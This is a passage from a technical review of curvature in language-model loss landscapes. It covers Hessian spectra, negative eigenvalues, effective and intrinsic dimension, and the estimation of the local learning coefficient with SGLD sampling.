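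For the other 94% of directions, about 158 million, the measurement shows only that their curvature is less than roughly a millionth of the largest. This is strong evidence that the great majority of directions are at least nearly flat compared with the steepest ones, but it doesn't show how many are exactly flat. If the power law continued to the last eigenvalue, the smallest would be just 15 times smaller than the one at rank 10 million, and none would be zero. That can't be exactly right, because the symmetry of the attention heads makes some eigenvalues zero, but these make up less than half a percent of the spectrum.

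Meterez and colleagues also tested how well a quadratic approximation describes the loss. In directions where the loss rises more slowly than a quadratic, for example as u⁴, the quadratic term is zero, so the approximation would miss the entire rise. From each checkpoint, they trained for another tenth of the run on the approximation instead of the true loss, then compared the results on the true loss. Starting from the 90% checkpoint, the approximation predicted the fall in loss to within 10% for almost the whole window at all three batch sizes. From the halfway point, it failed almost at once at batch sizes of 1 and 64, and after 1.9% of training at 1,024. Its accuracy late in training suggests that terms like u⁴ contribute little along the path that training takes under a decaying learning rate. With a constant learning rate, the approximation did much worse. The test also provides little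 evidence about directions in which training hardly moves.

### Larger models and shallower measurements

In *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure*, Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025) report Hessian spectra that follow a power law in well-trained language models and image networks, and derive the law from a maximum-entropy argument. According to Granziol and Juarev, the models in that study had fewer than a billion parameters. The study supports the view that the power law occurs in more than one model. But a fitted power law is positive at every rank, so it cannot show how many eigenvalues are zero. Zero eigenvalues would appear as a break from the power law far down the spectrum, where measurements are least reliable.

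Tang and colleagues also find that the power-law structure of a language model can predict how well the model generalises during training, whereas measures based on sharpness (the size of the largest eigenvalue) are nearly useless for this. In another version of their abstract, they limit the successful predictions to "some occasions".

The measurements of still larger models used far fewer Lanczos steps. The resolution limits in the table follow the h₁/m² rule.

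| Measurement | Parameters | Steps | Resolution limit | Negative eigenvalues of the Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meterez and colleagues | 168 million | 1,200 | h₁/1,440,000 | yes |
| Granziol, Pythia | 12 billion | 20 | h₁/400 | on Wikipedia text, but not on a larger sample of training data |
| Granziol, DeepSeek | 70 billion | 10 | h₁/100 | yes, larger than the positive ones |
| Granziol and Juarev, OpenAI | about 120 billion | 10 | h₁/100 | yes, very large |

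These runs can show the approximate size and sign of the outliers. For the 70-billion-parameter model, Granziol found a single Ritz value near zero that represented almost the whole spectrum. Extreme degeneracy would produce this peak, but so would a spectrum of the form h₁/i, which has no zeros, because only about 100 of its eigenvalues would be above the resolution limit.

Granziol measured the spectrum of a trained model with 1.5 billion parameters on random input and found a large peak near zero and no outliers. On news text, the same kind of model had outliers, which became more numerous as the sample grew, and a decay resembling a power law. The outliers therefore depend on structure in the text. Because the peak appears even on random input, its presence alone is not evidence of what a model has learned.

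Granziol and Juarev report that the spectrum of Pythia-160M barely changed when they used 30 times as much text. The spectrum of Pythia-1.4B was also fairly consistent across finite-difference step sizes. They conclude that the overall curvature becomes more stable as models grow. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, and the tail of the spectrum could vary even if the outlier eigenvalues are stable.

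### Negative curvature at checkpoints

All the studies in the table found negative eigenvalues, at least on some texts. They are most striking in the 70-billion-parameter model, where six of the ten Ritz values on Wikipedia text are negative. The lowest is about −82,000, and the highest of the ten is about 21,000. The weights of the Ritz values correspond to roughly 22 large negative eigenvalues and 28 large positive ones, though counts this small are very imprecise when estimated from a single random probe. Granziol finds the large negative eigenvalues strange, because moving along their eigenvectors would lower the loss steeply, and training should already have done so.

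The choice of text may partly explain the negative eigenvalues. A checkpoint can be near a minimum only for the loss that training reduced, and this model is a Llama model that DeepSeek trained further on the outputs of a larger one. Wikipedia text may differ from its latest training data. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia model's negative eigenvalues vanished on a larger sample of its training data, as this explanation predicts. On Wikipedia text, which Granziol treats as data outside the training set, a larger sample reduced all the eigenvalues but left large negative ones. For the OpenAI model, Granziol and Juarev think the negative eigenvalues suggest that it has not memorised the text. They call the result only indicative, since they don't know what the model was trained on, and they used sequences of just 64 tokens.

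Unfamiliar text cannot explain all the negative eigenvalues, because Meterez and colleagues also found them in models they had trained themselves. In the preconditioned Hessian, the negative eigenvalues were as large in magnitude as the positive ones at a batch size of 64, and much larger at 1,024. Their eigenvectors lie almost entirely in the first matrix of each layer's feed-forward block. Meterez and colleagues suspect the cause is neurons that almost never activate. Adam's estimate of the gradient size for such a neuron shrinks towards zero, and dividing by it magnifies any curvature. If so, these outliers are large partly because of Adam's rescaling, but the rescaling did not make them negative, since it leaves the number of negative eigenvalues unchanged.

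*WinQ* reports positive and negative eigenvalues in comparable numbers in a LLaMA model of about a billion parameters during training at low numerical precision. It concludes that the weights settle near saddle points, where the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. The share of eigenvalues it counts as zero, meaning smaller than 0.001 in absolute value, rose from 7% to 41% over 80,000 steps of 3-bit training and reached 63% in 1-bit training. But the largest eigenvalues also shrank with the precision, from 6 at 3 bits to less than 1 at 1 bit, and the share below a fixed cutoff would grow even if the whole spectrum had only shrunk in scale. The count also depends on where Lanczos places its Ritz values. The near-zero Ritz value of the 70-billion-parameter model was above 0.001 on Wikipedia text and far below it on news text, so this cutoff would count almost none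 of the directions as zero on Wikipedia text and almost all of them on news text.

The Hessian has no negative eigenvalues at a local minimum, so a checkpoint with negative eigenvalues is not a local minimum of the loss in question. Some nearby parameters then have a lower loss than the checkpoint, so their excess loss is below ε however small ε becomes. The volume of parameters with excess loss below ε therefore never shrinks to zero, and it has no useful exponent to serve as the local learning coefficient.

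The gradient g at a checkpoint is not zero. In a quadratic approximation, moving along eigenvector u_i, with eigenvalue h_i, could still reduce the loss by (g·u_i)²/(2h_i). For the Gauss–Newton matrix at the end of training, Meterez and colleagues found that this quantity falls only slowly with rank, as i^(−β) with β between 0.1 and 0.2. At that rate, nearly 90% of the reduction available between ranks 100,000 and 10 million would lie beyond rank 1 million, so the nearly flat directions would together account for most of the improvement the model had yet to make. Sampling noise may explain part of this pattern. Even if a model's predictions were exactly right, its gradient on a finite sample would not be zero, and the squared component along u_i would on average be proportional to h_i. Dividing by h_i would then give the same value for every direction, or β = 0, which is not far from the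 measured exponent.

### How curvature changes during pre-training

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, tracked sharpness, measured by the largest Hessian eigenvalues, in LLaMA-type models with 93 million and 170 million parameters. Sharpness is very low at initialisation, jumps at the first update, and then drops steeply early in training. They also plotted the loss along a fixed random direction and saw the valley widen. To second order, the rise in loss along such a direction depends on the sum of all the eigenvalues, so the fall in curvature is not confined to the few largest. Part of the widening could come from the weights growing, since a step of fixed length changes larger weights by a smaller proportion. Because of the early sharpness, the loss spiked and then stalled when Zhou and colleagues cut the initial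 period of low learning rates to 16 steps.

One comparison, made later in training, used batches of between 0.49 million and 7.8 million tokens. Smaller batches led to wider valleys but higher loss. However, the runs were compared after an equal number of steps, so the run with the largest batches had used 16 times as much text as the run with the smallest. The difference in width may therefore partly reflect how far each model had got in training.

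To explain the pattern, they model training as a noisy descent that eventually settles in valley i with a probability proportional to exp(−F_i/τ), where

F_i = L_i + (τ/2) log det H_i

Here L_i is the loss at the bottom of the valley, H_i is the Hessian there, and τ is the noise level, which is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Strong noise favours flat valleys, and weak noise favours deep ones. The formula requires every eigenvalue to be positive, because log det H is the sum of their logarithms, and a single zero would make it minus infinity. For a degenerate valley, one can use the volume law instead. The time spent there is then proportional to exp(−L_i/τ) multiplied by roughly τ^λ, which gives

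F_i ≈ L_i + λ_i τ log(1/τ)

This is the same tradeoff between accuracy and complexity as in Watanabe's free energy, with 1/τ in place of the number of samples. Applying it to real training is much harder to justify, because Zhou and colleagues assume an infinitely small learning rate, noise of a particular shape, and enough time for the process to settle.

For larger models, researchers have relied on cheaper substitutes for the largest eigenvalue. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics of LLMs*, lengthen the next training step until it would raise the loss, and divide 2 by the critical learning rate they find. They call the result critical sharpness, and it takes only five or six evaluations of the loss. For plain gradient descent on a quadratic loss, it equals

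Σ c_i² h_i / Σ c_i²

where c_i is the component of the gradient along eigenvector i. It is an average of the eigenvalues that can never exceed h₁, and it contains no information about directions in which the gradient is zero.

Kalra and colleagues applied this measure to checkpoints of the open model OLMo-2 7B. Critical sharpness fell rapidly at first, then rose through the rest of the 4-trillion-token pre-training and a further stage of 50 billion tokens. They checked in smaller transformers that the measure follows the largest eigenvalue of the preconditioned Hessian. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) finds that another substitute, based on perturbing the weights, closely follows the true largest eigenvalue over the pre-training of Pythia-14M.

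The late rise appears to conflict with the flattening that Zhou and colleagues observed, but the learning rate explains most of the difference. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom along eigenvector i by 1 − ηh_i. If h_i is greater than 2/η, the distance grows and training becomes unstable. In practice, h₁ tends to increase until it reaches this limit and then hovers around it, which is called the edge of stability. When the learning rate falls, the limit rises, and the curvature rises with it. The learning rate of OLMo-2 fell almost throughout training, whereas Zhou and colleagues kept theirs constant after the initial increase. In a smaller transformer, Kalra and colleagues saw the largest preconditioned eigenvalue fall as the learning rate increased, stay level while the rate was constant, and rise as it decayed.

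Meterez and colleagues tested the same idea by changing the learning rate and batch size at their checkpoints. Most of the training took place within a factor of two of instability. The stability limit depended on the ratio of learning rate to batch size for the two smaller batch sizes, and on the learning rate alone for the largest. They also saw signs of curvature growing as the learning rate decayed. This is compatible with their finding that the spectrum hardly changed in the second half of training, because a doubling at the top is easy to miss on a plot covering six orders of magnitude.

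The largest eigenvalues are a poor guide to a model's internal development, because a rise late in training may only reflect a decrease in the learning rate. The tail of the spectrum is a better candidate, since its exponent did not depend on the batch size, but nobody has tracked it through the training of a large model.

### Curvature between layers

Many methods for optimising and compressing models treat the Hessian as block-diagonal, ignoring the terms that link parameters in different layers. Granziol and Juarev tested this assumption by drawing a random vector v and computing its product with the full Hessian. For each layer, they then set v to zero outside that layer, computed the product again, and compared the two results within the layer. If the Hessian were block-diagonal, the results would be identical.

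For the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, which has 28 layers, the relative error of 0.94 and the cosine similarity of 0.31 are consistent with each other. With a random v, a layer's own contribution is uncorrelated on average with those of the other layers, so the squared error, 88%, is approximately the other layers' share. The squared cosine, about 10%, is the layer's own share.

A 24-layer language model for code with 1.3 billion parameters did even worse, with an error of 1.21 and a cosine of 0.004. Only the final layer had a much higher cosine. This result is less convincing because an average error above 1 suggests that numerical noise in the products played a part. If the contributions are uncorrelated, the part from the other layers should not on average be larger than the whole.

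*Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks* (2025) takes the opposite view, arguing that the Hessian approaches a block-diagonal form as the number of classes grows. This would apply to language models because they have large vocabularies. The theory covers simple models at random initialisation, and the paper cites reports of a similar structure in GPT-2 and OPT-125M. The Qwen figures are compatible with both views. If curvature were spread evenly over the matrix, each of 28 equal layers would account for 1/28 of its own product, or 3.6%. The measured share is 10%, nearly three times that, so the diagonal blocks do stand out, but the other 27 layers together still account for more of the product.

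Many tiny entries in a column of the Hessian can add up to a much larger norm. Granziol found that practically every entry in a randomly chosen column of Pythia-12B's Hessian was below 10⁻⁷, and takes this as evidence that the matrix is sparse to within machine precision. But a column has 11.8 billion entries, and if each were 10⁻⁹, the column's Euclidean norm would be about 10⁻⁴.

Measuring blocks separately also undercounts degeneracy. If a change within one block has zero curvature in the Gauss–Newton matrix, it alters no prediction to first order, so it is also a zero direction of the whole matrix. But some changes leave the predictions unchanged only when several blocks change together. For example, the value–output symmetry of an attention head requires a change in both matrices at once. A spectrum for the whole layer includes these flat directions, while separate spectra for the two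 matrices miss them. Spectra of single components, such as those that Ji and colleagues computed for Pythia-1B, have the same limitation.

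## Effective dimension and its dependence on a cutoff

A spectrum gives the curvature of every direction, but two checkpoints are easier to compare by a single number. The usual choice is the effective dimension,

N(z) = Σ h_i/(h_i + z)

where the sum runs over all d eigenvalues and z is a positive cutoff. An eigenvalue a hundred times larger than z adds 0.99 to the sum, one equal to z adds ½, and one a hundred times smaller adds about 0.01. A zero eigenvalue adds nothing. N(z) is therefore a soft count of the directions that curve, and one could take d − N(z) as a measure of how degenerate the model is. That would be reasonable if the count depended little on z, but for spectra like those of language models it depends on z very strongly.

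The formula also assumes that no eigenvalue is negative. An eigenvalue of −0.9z would add −9 to the count, and one of −1.1z would add 11. Since the Hessian of a real checkpoint has negative eigenvalues, the count makes sense only for the Gauss–Newton matrix.

### Parameters determined by the data

Statisticians began using the formula in 1979 to judge how well smooth curves fit data, and Gull brought it into Bayesian image reconstruction in 1989. MacKay, crediting Gull, applied it to neural networks in *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets* in 1992.

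MacKay considers a network trained to minimise βE_D + αE_W, where E_D is half the sum of squared errors and E_W is half the sum of squared parameters. In Bayesian terms, β is one over the variance of the noise in the data, and α is one over the variance of a Gaussian prior centred on zero. Let b_i be the curvature of βE_D along direction i. Before any data arrive, the variance of the parameter in that direction is 1/α. Afterwards it is 1/(b_i + α), so the data reduce the variance by a fraction b_i/(b_i + α). MacKay calls the sum of these fractions over all directions the effective number of parameters determined by the data.

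MacKay's companion paper, *Bayesian Interpolation*, uses the effective number of parameters to estimate the noise level and to choose α. Each well-determined parameter fits about one data point's worth of noise, so to estimate the noise level one should subtract the effective number of parameters, rather than the full number, from the number of data points. At the most probable value of α, α times the sum of the squared parameters equals the effective number of parameters. When MacKay fitted a curve made of 60 bell-shaped functions, this rule gave α = 2.5, with an error range from 1.3 to 5.0.

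Moody independently arrived at the same sum in a formula for predicting a network's error on new data. MacKay warns that the formula is not always a good predictor, because it assumes that new inputs fall exactly where the old ones did, and this breaks down for models with too many parameters.

Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, revived the idea to explain why very large networks do not overfit. They trained image classifiers of different widths and computed N(z) from the Hessian of the training loss. Among networks with a training loss below 0.1, N(z) had a correlation of 0.94 with test loss. The logarithm of the path norm, which depends only on the sizes of the weights, correlated equally well with test loss and better with test error (0.98, against 0.92 for N(z)). The correlations for N(z) are therefore weak evidence that curvature controls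 generalisation.

Maddox and colleagues illustrated what a low count means with a classifier of 2,181 parameters, small enough for them to compute every eigenvector. They trained it on points arranged in a two-dimensional spiral. Moving the parameters by half their total length, about 10 units, along the 500 flattest eigenvectors left every point's label unchanged, while a step of 0.1 along the three steepest moved the decision boundary substantially. But they also found that the loss eventually becomes large even along the flattest directions.

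They expected such directions because the network had more parameters than data points, and a linear model with k parameters and n < k data points has at least k − n directions that the data do not constrain. This argument does not carry over to language models. Meterez and colleagues trained their 168-million-parameter model on 3 billion tokens, about 18 per parameter.

### What the cutoff stands for

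For a loss averaged over n tokens, the data term in the Bayesian calculation is n times the loss, so b_i = nh_i. Dividing the top and bottom of each fraction by n gives N(z) with the cutoff z = α/n, which is the precision of the prior divided by the amount of data. For a regression with noise variance σ², the cutoff is ασ²/n, so noisier data raise the cutoff and lower N(z).

One can also read z as a tolerance for loss. A step of length r along direction i raises a quadratic loss by ½h_i r², so setting z = 2ε/r² separates the directions in which the step raises the loss by more than ε from the rest. If r is the width of the prior, 1/√α, and ε is 1/(2n), then z is again α/n.

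For a language model, none of these quantities has an obvious value. In ordinary training the term αE_W corresponds to weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero, and Meterez and colleagues trained without it. Strictly, α and z are then zero, and N(0) is the number of nonzero eigenvalues, which no Lanczos run can count, so the researcher has to pick z. Choosing the settings of a sampler that estimates the local learning coefficient also fixes a cutoff of this kind.

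N(z) also changes with the units of the parameters, as the eigenvalues do, so Maddox and colleagues compare only models with the same parameterisation.

### A gap gives a stable count and a power law does not

The exact cutoff would hardly matter if the spectrum had a wide gap. For example, if 1,000 of a model's 150 million eigenvalues equal h₁ and the rest are 10¹⁵ times smaller, any cutoff well inside the gap gives a count of about 1,000. Maddox and colleagues rely on such a gap, which earlier studies had reported for image classifiers. The gap also lets them compute N(z) for their larger networks from only the 100 leading eigenvalues, although this caps the count at 100.

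The measured tail of a language model's Gauss–Newton spectrum follows a power law with an exponent close to 1, so consider the idealised spectrum h_i = h₁/i. Let a = h₁/z, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the cutoff. Each term of the sum becomes

(h₁/i) / (h₁/i + z) = a/(a + i)

and replacing the sum over i from 1 to d by an integral gives

N ≈ a ln(1 + d/a)

For d = 150 million, the two spectra give the following counts.

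| a = h₁/z | N with the gap | N with the power law | Power-law N as a share of d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10² | 990 | 1,400 | 0.001% |
| 10⁴ | 1,000 | 96,000 | 0.06% |
| 10⁶ | 1,000 | 5.0 million | 3.3% |
| 10⁸ | 1,015 | 92 million | 61% |

Under the power law, the same model appears to use a thousandth of a percent of its parameters or most of them, depending on the cutoff z. Halving the cutoff from a = 10⁴ raises the effective dimension from 96,000 to 178,000. On the Bayesian reading, where z = α/n, a hundred times more text would lower the cutoff a hundredfold and raise the effective dimension from 96,000 to 5 million, even if the spectrum stayed the same.

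At a = 10⁴, N(z) is also much larger than the number of eigenvalues above the cutoff. There are 10,000 of these, and they contribute about 6,900 to N(z), or 7%. The other 93% comes from a very large number of directions with curvature below z, each of which adds little. MacKay noted that the approximation behind the error range for α requires that no more than a few eigenvalues lie within a factor of e (about 2.7) of the cutoff, but here about 23,500 do.

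These figures extrapolate far beyond what anyone has measured. Meterez and colleagues matched the tails of their spectra only up to rank 10 million, and their nominal resolution may not extend even that far. Suppose the first 10 million eigenvalues follow h₁/i. Each of the remaining 140 million could then lie anywhere between zero and the value at rank 10 million. The count must be between 69,000 and 209,000 at a = 10⁴, and between 2.4 million and 15 million at a = 10⁶. These ranges do not overlap, so in this example the choice of cutoff affects the count more than the unknown eigenvalues do.

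The count also depends on the exponent. At a = 10⁴, it rises from 96,000 to 163,000 when the exponent changes from 1 to 0.96, the value measured for the Gauss–Newton tail. With 0.65, the value for the tail of the Hessian's positive eigenvalues, it would be about 15 million. These figures exaggerate the difference between the two matrices, because their largest eigenvalues agree and the power laws hold only for smaller ones. Still, an effective dimension is almost uninformative about a language model unless the matrix and cutoff are also reported.

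N(z) cannot distinguish exactly flat directions from nearly flat ones, since a direction with eigenvalue z/10⁶ adds only about a millionth to the total, and an exactly flat one adds zero. Urdshals and colleagues go further and say there is only a weak theoretical basis for deriving an effective dimension from the Hessian spectrum.

### The intrinsic dimension of fine-tuning

Much smaller numbers circulate under similar names. The best known is the intrinsic dimension, which Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, measured by training a network inside a random subspace. Instead of adjusting all D parameters, they set

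θ = θ₀ + Pv

where θ₀ is the starting point, P is a fixed random matrix with D rows and k columns, and v is a list of k numbers. Training changes only v. They repeated this for increasing k and recorded the smallest value at which the network reached 90% of the performance of ordinary training. In a toy problem built to have an intrinsic dimension of 10, the method returned 10.

*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) started from pre-trained language models instead. RoBERTa-Large, with about 355 million parameters, needed only 207 trained numbers to reach 90% of full fine-tuning performance at recognising paraphrases, and 774 at recognising duplicate questions. The smaller RoBERTa-Base needed 896 for each task. *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces* (2023) reported 1,861 for paraphrases with BERT-base,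 which has 110 million parameters. Aghajanyan and colleagues call their estimates crude and think the true values are probably much lower, because they tried only random subspaces of one convenient type.

*Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) defines the intrinsic dimension of a set of solutions as the smallest k for which a random k-dimensional plane meets the set with probability one. If the solutions form a flat sheet, this is the number of parameters, D, minus the dimension of the sheet. The paper gives the example of D parameters that only have to add up to 1. The solutions form a flat sheet of dimension D − 1, and almost every line through the origin crosses it, so training one number is enough. If RoBERTa's solutions also formed a flat sheet, an intrinsic dimension of a few hundred would mean that all but a few hundred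 of its directions are flat.

For other shapes, intrinsic dimension has little to do with local degeneracy. Araya and colleagues prove that every bounded set of solutions has intrinsic dimension D, however thick it is. If the loss is exactly zero throughout a ball around the checkpoint and positive outside it, the checkpoint is as degenerate as possible, with a local learning coefficient of zero. But the intrinsic dimension is still D, its largest value, because a random plane with fewer than D dimensions can miss the ball. The intrinsic dimension depends on how the solutions extend through the whole parameter space. Its advantage over N(z) is that stretching or rotating the parameter space leaves it unchanged.

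The 90% threshold used in experiments reintroduces a cutoff. Araya and colleagues point out that accepting imperfect performance amounts to thickening the set of solutions, which makes it easier for a random subspace to intersect. A landscape with no degeneracy can then have a tiny intrinsic dimension. Suppose one direction has curvature h, the other 355 million all have curvature h/10¹², and the starting point is displaced only along the steep direction. A typical random line through that point is nearly parallel to the flat directions, so correcting the error requires moving a long way along it. Moving that far in the flat directions raises the loss so little that the excess loss at the best point on the line is 99.96% lower than at the start. Training a single number is therefore typically enough, although every eigenvalue is positive and the local learning coefficient is D/2, its maximum.

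A low intrinsic dimension is therefore some evidence that the loss of the fine-tuning task has many nearly flat directions. Deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing requires one yes-or-no answer per pair, while pre-training requires a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. A direction that has no effect on paraphrase recognition may matter a great deal for predicting text. The measured dimension also depends on the task and on what the model has already learned. When Aghajanyan and colleagues repeated the measurement every 10,000 updates during a pre-training run, they could not obtain a number for every checkpoint and task, because in some cases even full fine-tuning did no better than always giving the most common answer, and in others training was unstable. Urdshals and colleagues consider it unclear how this intrinsic dimension relates to the effective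 dimension of the pre-trained model.

### Learning to reason with 13 parameters

Reinforcement learning has brought the number of trained parameters down further. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, started from LoRA, a method that leaves a weight matrix W frozen and trains a low-rank correction to it. Their version, TinyLoRA, changes the matrix to

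W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

where U, Σ and V contain the leading singular directions of W, that is, the directions it amplifies most. The P's are small fixed random matrices, and only the numbers v₁ to v_u are trained. Different layers can share the same numbers, which brings the total down to as little as one.

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion parameters, on 7,500 primary-school maths problems. The model wrote four answers to each problem, and the training algorithm reinforced the correct ones. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91% with 13 trained parameters, which take up 26 bytes, and to 95% with 120. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions reached only 83% and 84% with the same numbers of parameters. The size of the gain is uncertain, because another of their tables lists the untrained model at 88.2% and a smaller Qwen model at 76.0%. Measured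 from 88.2%, training 13 parameters on harder problems added less than four points on the same test.

The results on harder tests are more convincing. Averaged over six benchmarks, the model scored 40.3% before training, 50.1% with 13 trained parameters, 53.2% with 196, and 55.2% with all 7.6 billion. Training 13 parameters gave about two thirds of the improvement from training all of them.

Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and that training mainly changed its style, for example by making its answers longer. They also argue that a reward carries little information, at most one bit per answer if answers are only right or wrong, whereas supervised training pushes the model to reproduce every detail of the worked solutions. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance, and may have seen similar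 problems in pre-training. All the experiments were on mathematics.

None of this shows that the pre-trained model sits in a degenerate part of its landscape. The 13 parameters work because small changes in them alter the model's answers a great deal, so these directions are not flat. Training never moved along the billions of other directions, which could be flat, nearly flat or steep. The number 13 is also not an intrinsic dimension in the sense of Araya and colleagues, because TinyLoRA uses a subspace built from the leading singular directions of the weights rather than a random one.

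### The Fisher matrix of the output

The formula for N(z) also appears in recent work on a much smaller matrix. Just before a language model produces its token scores, its internal state is a vector h, usually of a few hundred to a few thousand numbers. The unembedding holds one vector w_a for each token a. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) studies the covariance of the vectors w_a when tokens are drawn with the model's own probabilities. This covariance is the Fisher matrix of the output with respect to h, and it measures how much a small change in h alters the prediction. Each context has its own matrix.

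For models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the eigenvalues fall roughly as one over their rank between ranks 2 and 80. Picozzi predicts them without computing the matrix's eigenvalues, by multiplying each token's probability by the squared distance of its (standardised) vector from the average vector and sorting the results from largest to smallest. Using these values in place of the eigenvalues in the formula for N(z) predicts the effective dimension with no fitted parameters. On 64 new contexts for each of nine models from five families, the typical error was between 3% and 5% of the full range. In a comparison of 14 models from seven families, the token probabilities alone predicted the effective dimension better, while the token vectors helped to predict how fast the eigenvalues fall.

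A low effective dimension here mostly reflects the model's confidence in its prediction. If a model gives nearly all its probability to one token, the covariance is close to zero and so is the effective dimension at any fixed cutoff, whatever the state of the weights. Every parameter below the unembedding affects the prediction only through h, so for those parameters the Gauss–Newton matrix of a single token is this covariance multiplied on both sides by the derivatives of h. But the full Gauss–Newton matrix averages over millions of tokens with different derivatives, and directions that have no effect in one context may have an effect in another. The exponents are near 1 in both cases, but this does not establish a common cause, because Picozzi's result concerns the first 80 eigenvalues in one context, whereas the power law in the weights covers ranks from 100,000 to 10 million of an average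 over contexts.

### The rank of activations

Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, use "effective dimension" for another quantity. They record the activations inside a model's feed-forward blocks on a batch of tokens and compute their covariance matrix. Its eigenvalues s_i are variances of activations, not curvatures of the loss. They calculate two ranks from these eigenvalues. The "hard" rank is (Σs_i)²/Σs_i², which the largest eigenvalues dominate. The "soft" rank is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues, rescaled to sum to 1, and gives more weight to the smaller ones. Their effective dimension is roughly the harmonic mean of the two ranks.

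These definitions need no cutoff, but they still give different values when the spectrum has a long tail. For 2,048 eigenvalues, with the i-th proportional to 1/i, the hard rank is 41, the soft rank is 281 and the effective dimension is 71. Jha and Reagen found a similar difference when they trained LLaMA-style models of 70, 130 and 250 million parameters with feed-forward blocks of eight different widths. The soft rank grew almost in proportion to the width, with exponents between 0.87 and 1.07. The hard rank grew much more slowly, with exponents between 0.41 and 0.60, and the fits were poor. Widening a block mainly added directions in which the activations varied little.

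If a block's activations had no component along some direction, the weights in the next matrix that multiply that component could change freely without affecting the matrix's output. If that output has width 768, each unused direction makes 768 weight directions exactly flat. But a hard rank of 41 out of 2,048 does not mean that the other 2,007 directions are unused. In the 1/i example, the activations vary along all of those directions, and the corresponding weights have small but positive curvature wherever the block's output affects the predictions.

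## The local learning coefficient and how it is estimated

The definition of the local learning coefficient λ contains no cutoff, but the sampler that Lau and colleagues (AISTATS, May 2025) use to estimate it introduces one through its settings. According to Ji and colleagues, researchers have applied this and related methods to Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores other models' answers.

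### From volume to average loss

Let θ* be the checkpoint and K = L(θ) − L(θ*) the excess loss at a nearby θ. Suppose one draws parameters from a small ball around θ* with probability proportional to exp(−nβK). The number nβ is the inverse temperature, and the larger it is, the more rarely parameters with a high loss turn up. By the volume law with multiplicity 1, parameters with an excess loss close to ε occupy a volume proportional to ε^(λ−1), the derivative of ε^λ. The excess loss of a random draw therefore has a probability density proportional to

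ε^(λ−1) exp(−nβε)

This is a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ) and variance λ/(nβ)². Multiplying the average excess loss by nβ gives λ. The result does not depend on nβ, provided nβ is large enough for the volume law to hold at losses around λ/(nβ). With the loss L_n on n samples in place of the population loss, the estimator is

λ̂ = nβ (E[L_n(θ)] − L_n(θ*))

where E is the average over the draws. At nβ = 1,000, for example, the draws for the regular bowl u² + v² have an average excess loss of 0.001, which gives λ̂ = 1. For u⁴ the average is 0.00025, which gives ¼.

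Lau and colleagues derive the same formula from the free energy, which near θ* is about nL_n(θ*) + λ log n. Subtracting nL_n(θ*) and dividing by log n would give λ, but the free energy is too hard to compute. Watanabe proved that at β = 1/log n the average of nL_n over the draws has the same two leading terms. Replacing the free energy with that average gives the estimator at this temperature.

If the multiplicity is greater than 1, the logarithm in the volume law lowers the estimate by an amount that shrinks only as 1/log(nβ). *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) calculates that for u²v², where λ is ½, a perfect sampler at nβ = 10,000 would return 0.43.

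### One run of the sampler

Confining the draws to a ball is awkward in practice, so Lau and colleagues use a Gaussian pull towards the checkpoint instead. The draws come from the localized posterior

p(θ) ∝ exp(−nβL_n(θ) − (γ/2)|θ − θ*|²)

where γ is the strength of the localization. Along an exactly flat direction, the draws spread around θ* with a standard deviation of 1/√γ.

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced in 2011, produces approximate draws from this distribution by a noisy version of gradient descent. A step of size s changes the parameters by

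Δθ = (s/2)[−nβ∇L_B(θ) + γ(θ* − θ)] + √s ξ

Here L_B is the loss on a random minibatch of data, and ξ is a list of independent standard Gaussian numbers. The gradient term moves the parameters downhill, the γ term pulls them back to the checkpoint, and the noise drives them outwards. A run proceeds as follows:

1. Compute L_n(θ*) on the whole dataset and start at θ = θ*.
2. Draw a minibatch, compute its loss and gradient at the current θ, and record the loss.
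3. Draw the noise ξ and update θ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of steps.
5. Discard the losses from the early part of the run, called the burn-in, and average the rest.
6. Subtract L_n(θ*) and multiply by nβ.

Each step takes about as much compute as a step of ordinary training. Lau and colleagues used a million data samples for their largest test networks, which had about 100 million parameters. They set the minibatch size to 500, γ = 1 and s = 2 × 10⁻⁸, and ran 50,000 steps, keeping the last 5,000. With β = 1/log n, nβ was about 72,000.

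The theory assumes a bounded region rather than a Gaussian pull. Lau and colleagues show that the average loss under the localized posterior has the right form, with some coefficient in front of log n. They conjecture that this coefficient equals λ under suitable conditions on γ. The pull also does not guarantee that the draws stay usefully close. In Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues found that draws under standard localization moved each weight by several times its own magnitude.

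### Half an effective dimension

Suppose the loss near θ* is an exact quadratic bowl with eigenvalues h_i, and let x_i be the displacement along eigenvector i. The localized posterior is then a product of independent Gaussians, one for each x_i, with variance 1/(nβh_i + γ). The average of ½h_i x_i² is ½h_i/(nβh_i + γ). Adding these up and multiplying by nβ gives

λ̂ = ½ Σ nβh_i/(nβh_i + γ) = ½ Σ h_i/(h_i + z), with z = γ/(nβ)

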